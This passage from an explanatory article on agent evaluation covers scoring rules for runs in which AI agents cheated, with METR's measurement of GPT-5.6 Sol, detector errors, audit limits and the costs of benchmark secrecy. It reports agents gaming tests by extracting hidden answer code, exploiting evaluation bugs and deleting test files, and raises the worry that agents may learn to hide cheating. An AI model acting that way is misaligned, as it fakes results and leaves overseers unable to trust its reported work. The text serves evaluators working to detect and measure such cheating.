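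The rule is weaker when a participant has several accounts, because each account gets its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The rule also hides real improvements smaller than the margin, so developers need a separate visible set for everyday work. A lucky run can still clear the margin, so evaluators should rerun a new leader before publishing its score.

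### Scoring runs that cheated

Even with a well-tested evaluation, evaluators will sometimes catch an agent cheating and have to decide how to count the run. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

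| How the cheating runs count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The estimate would be several times higher under either of the other rules. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

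As a simpler example of what each rule measures, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 pass honestly, 30 fail honestly and 20 pass by cheating.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Cheating runs left out | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| Cheating counts as success | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Counting cheating as failure measures how much honest work the agent delivered, which is what a company deploying it would usually want to know. This can understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of the same tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures only how good the agent is at passing, whether honestly or not.

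Excluding runs in which the agent took shortcuts assumes that it would have done as well on the missing tasks as on the rest. Thaman found that models take more shortcuts when honest work is harder, so the remaining tasks are probably easier than the missing ones. Excluding these runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

The best solution is to remove the shortcut and run those 20 attempts again. If the agent then passes 8 of them, its score is 58%. If the evaluator can't rerun them, the first and last rules give a range, here 50% to 70%. If detection were perfect, that range would contain the score the agent would get without the shortcut. Evaluators should publish the rate of cheating beside the score, since a user may be more concerned by an agent that fakes its results than by one that fails openly.

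### What detectors and audits miss

All these rules depend on detecting the cheating. If a detector catches 15 of the 20 cheating runs and wrongly flags one of the 50 honest passes, the score that counts cheating as failure is 54% instead of 50%.

Different detectors make different mistakes. In *EvilGenie*, a check for edited test files flagged Gemini for deleting them, apparently to tidy up after a correct solution. A GPT-5 judge did better, with one false alarm and no known misses on the clearly specified problems. But Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed cases to test it on. They read the solutions that at least one detector flagged and only a sample of the rest, so they don't know how many cases all the detectors missed.

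*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known shortcuts in an environment so that ordinary code, rather than a judge, can record whether an agent uses them. This reliably detects use of the planted shortcuts but provides no information about others.

An audit can also end before the attacker finds every exploit. Zeng and colleagues' loop can stop after three failed attacks in a round. An exploit that each attempt has a 30% chance of finding will survive all three about a third of the time. On one KernelBench task, the loop stopped after three failed attacks, but Opus 5 later found another way to cheat. An audit report should therefore state which models attacked, what they could see and how many attempts they had. The owner should repeat the audit when stronger models appear.

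A fall in detected cheating can mean that agents have learned to hide it. METR was partly reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, and says that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could be more worrying. OpenAI does not train its models against their written reasoning, which METR says reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions.

### The cost of secrecy

Hiding the grader's code makes cheating harder. Even after hardening, Opus 5 cheated successfully in 12% of attempts without the code and 63% with it. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI and Scale AI found hundreds of defects in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they could inspect the tasks, tests and solutions. If a company reports a score on its own secret tasks, readers can't check for such defects or for tuning.

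Private access does not make an outside evaluator fully independent. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood that it was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

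A benchmark's owner can reduce this drawback by publishing the grading method and a sample of tasks from the start, and by letting an auditor examine the rest and publish the findings. When the owner retires withheld tasks, it can release them with the agents' runs so that anyone can check the old scores.
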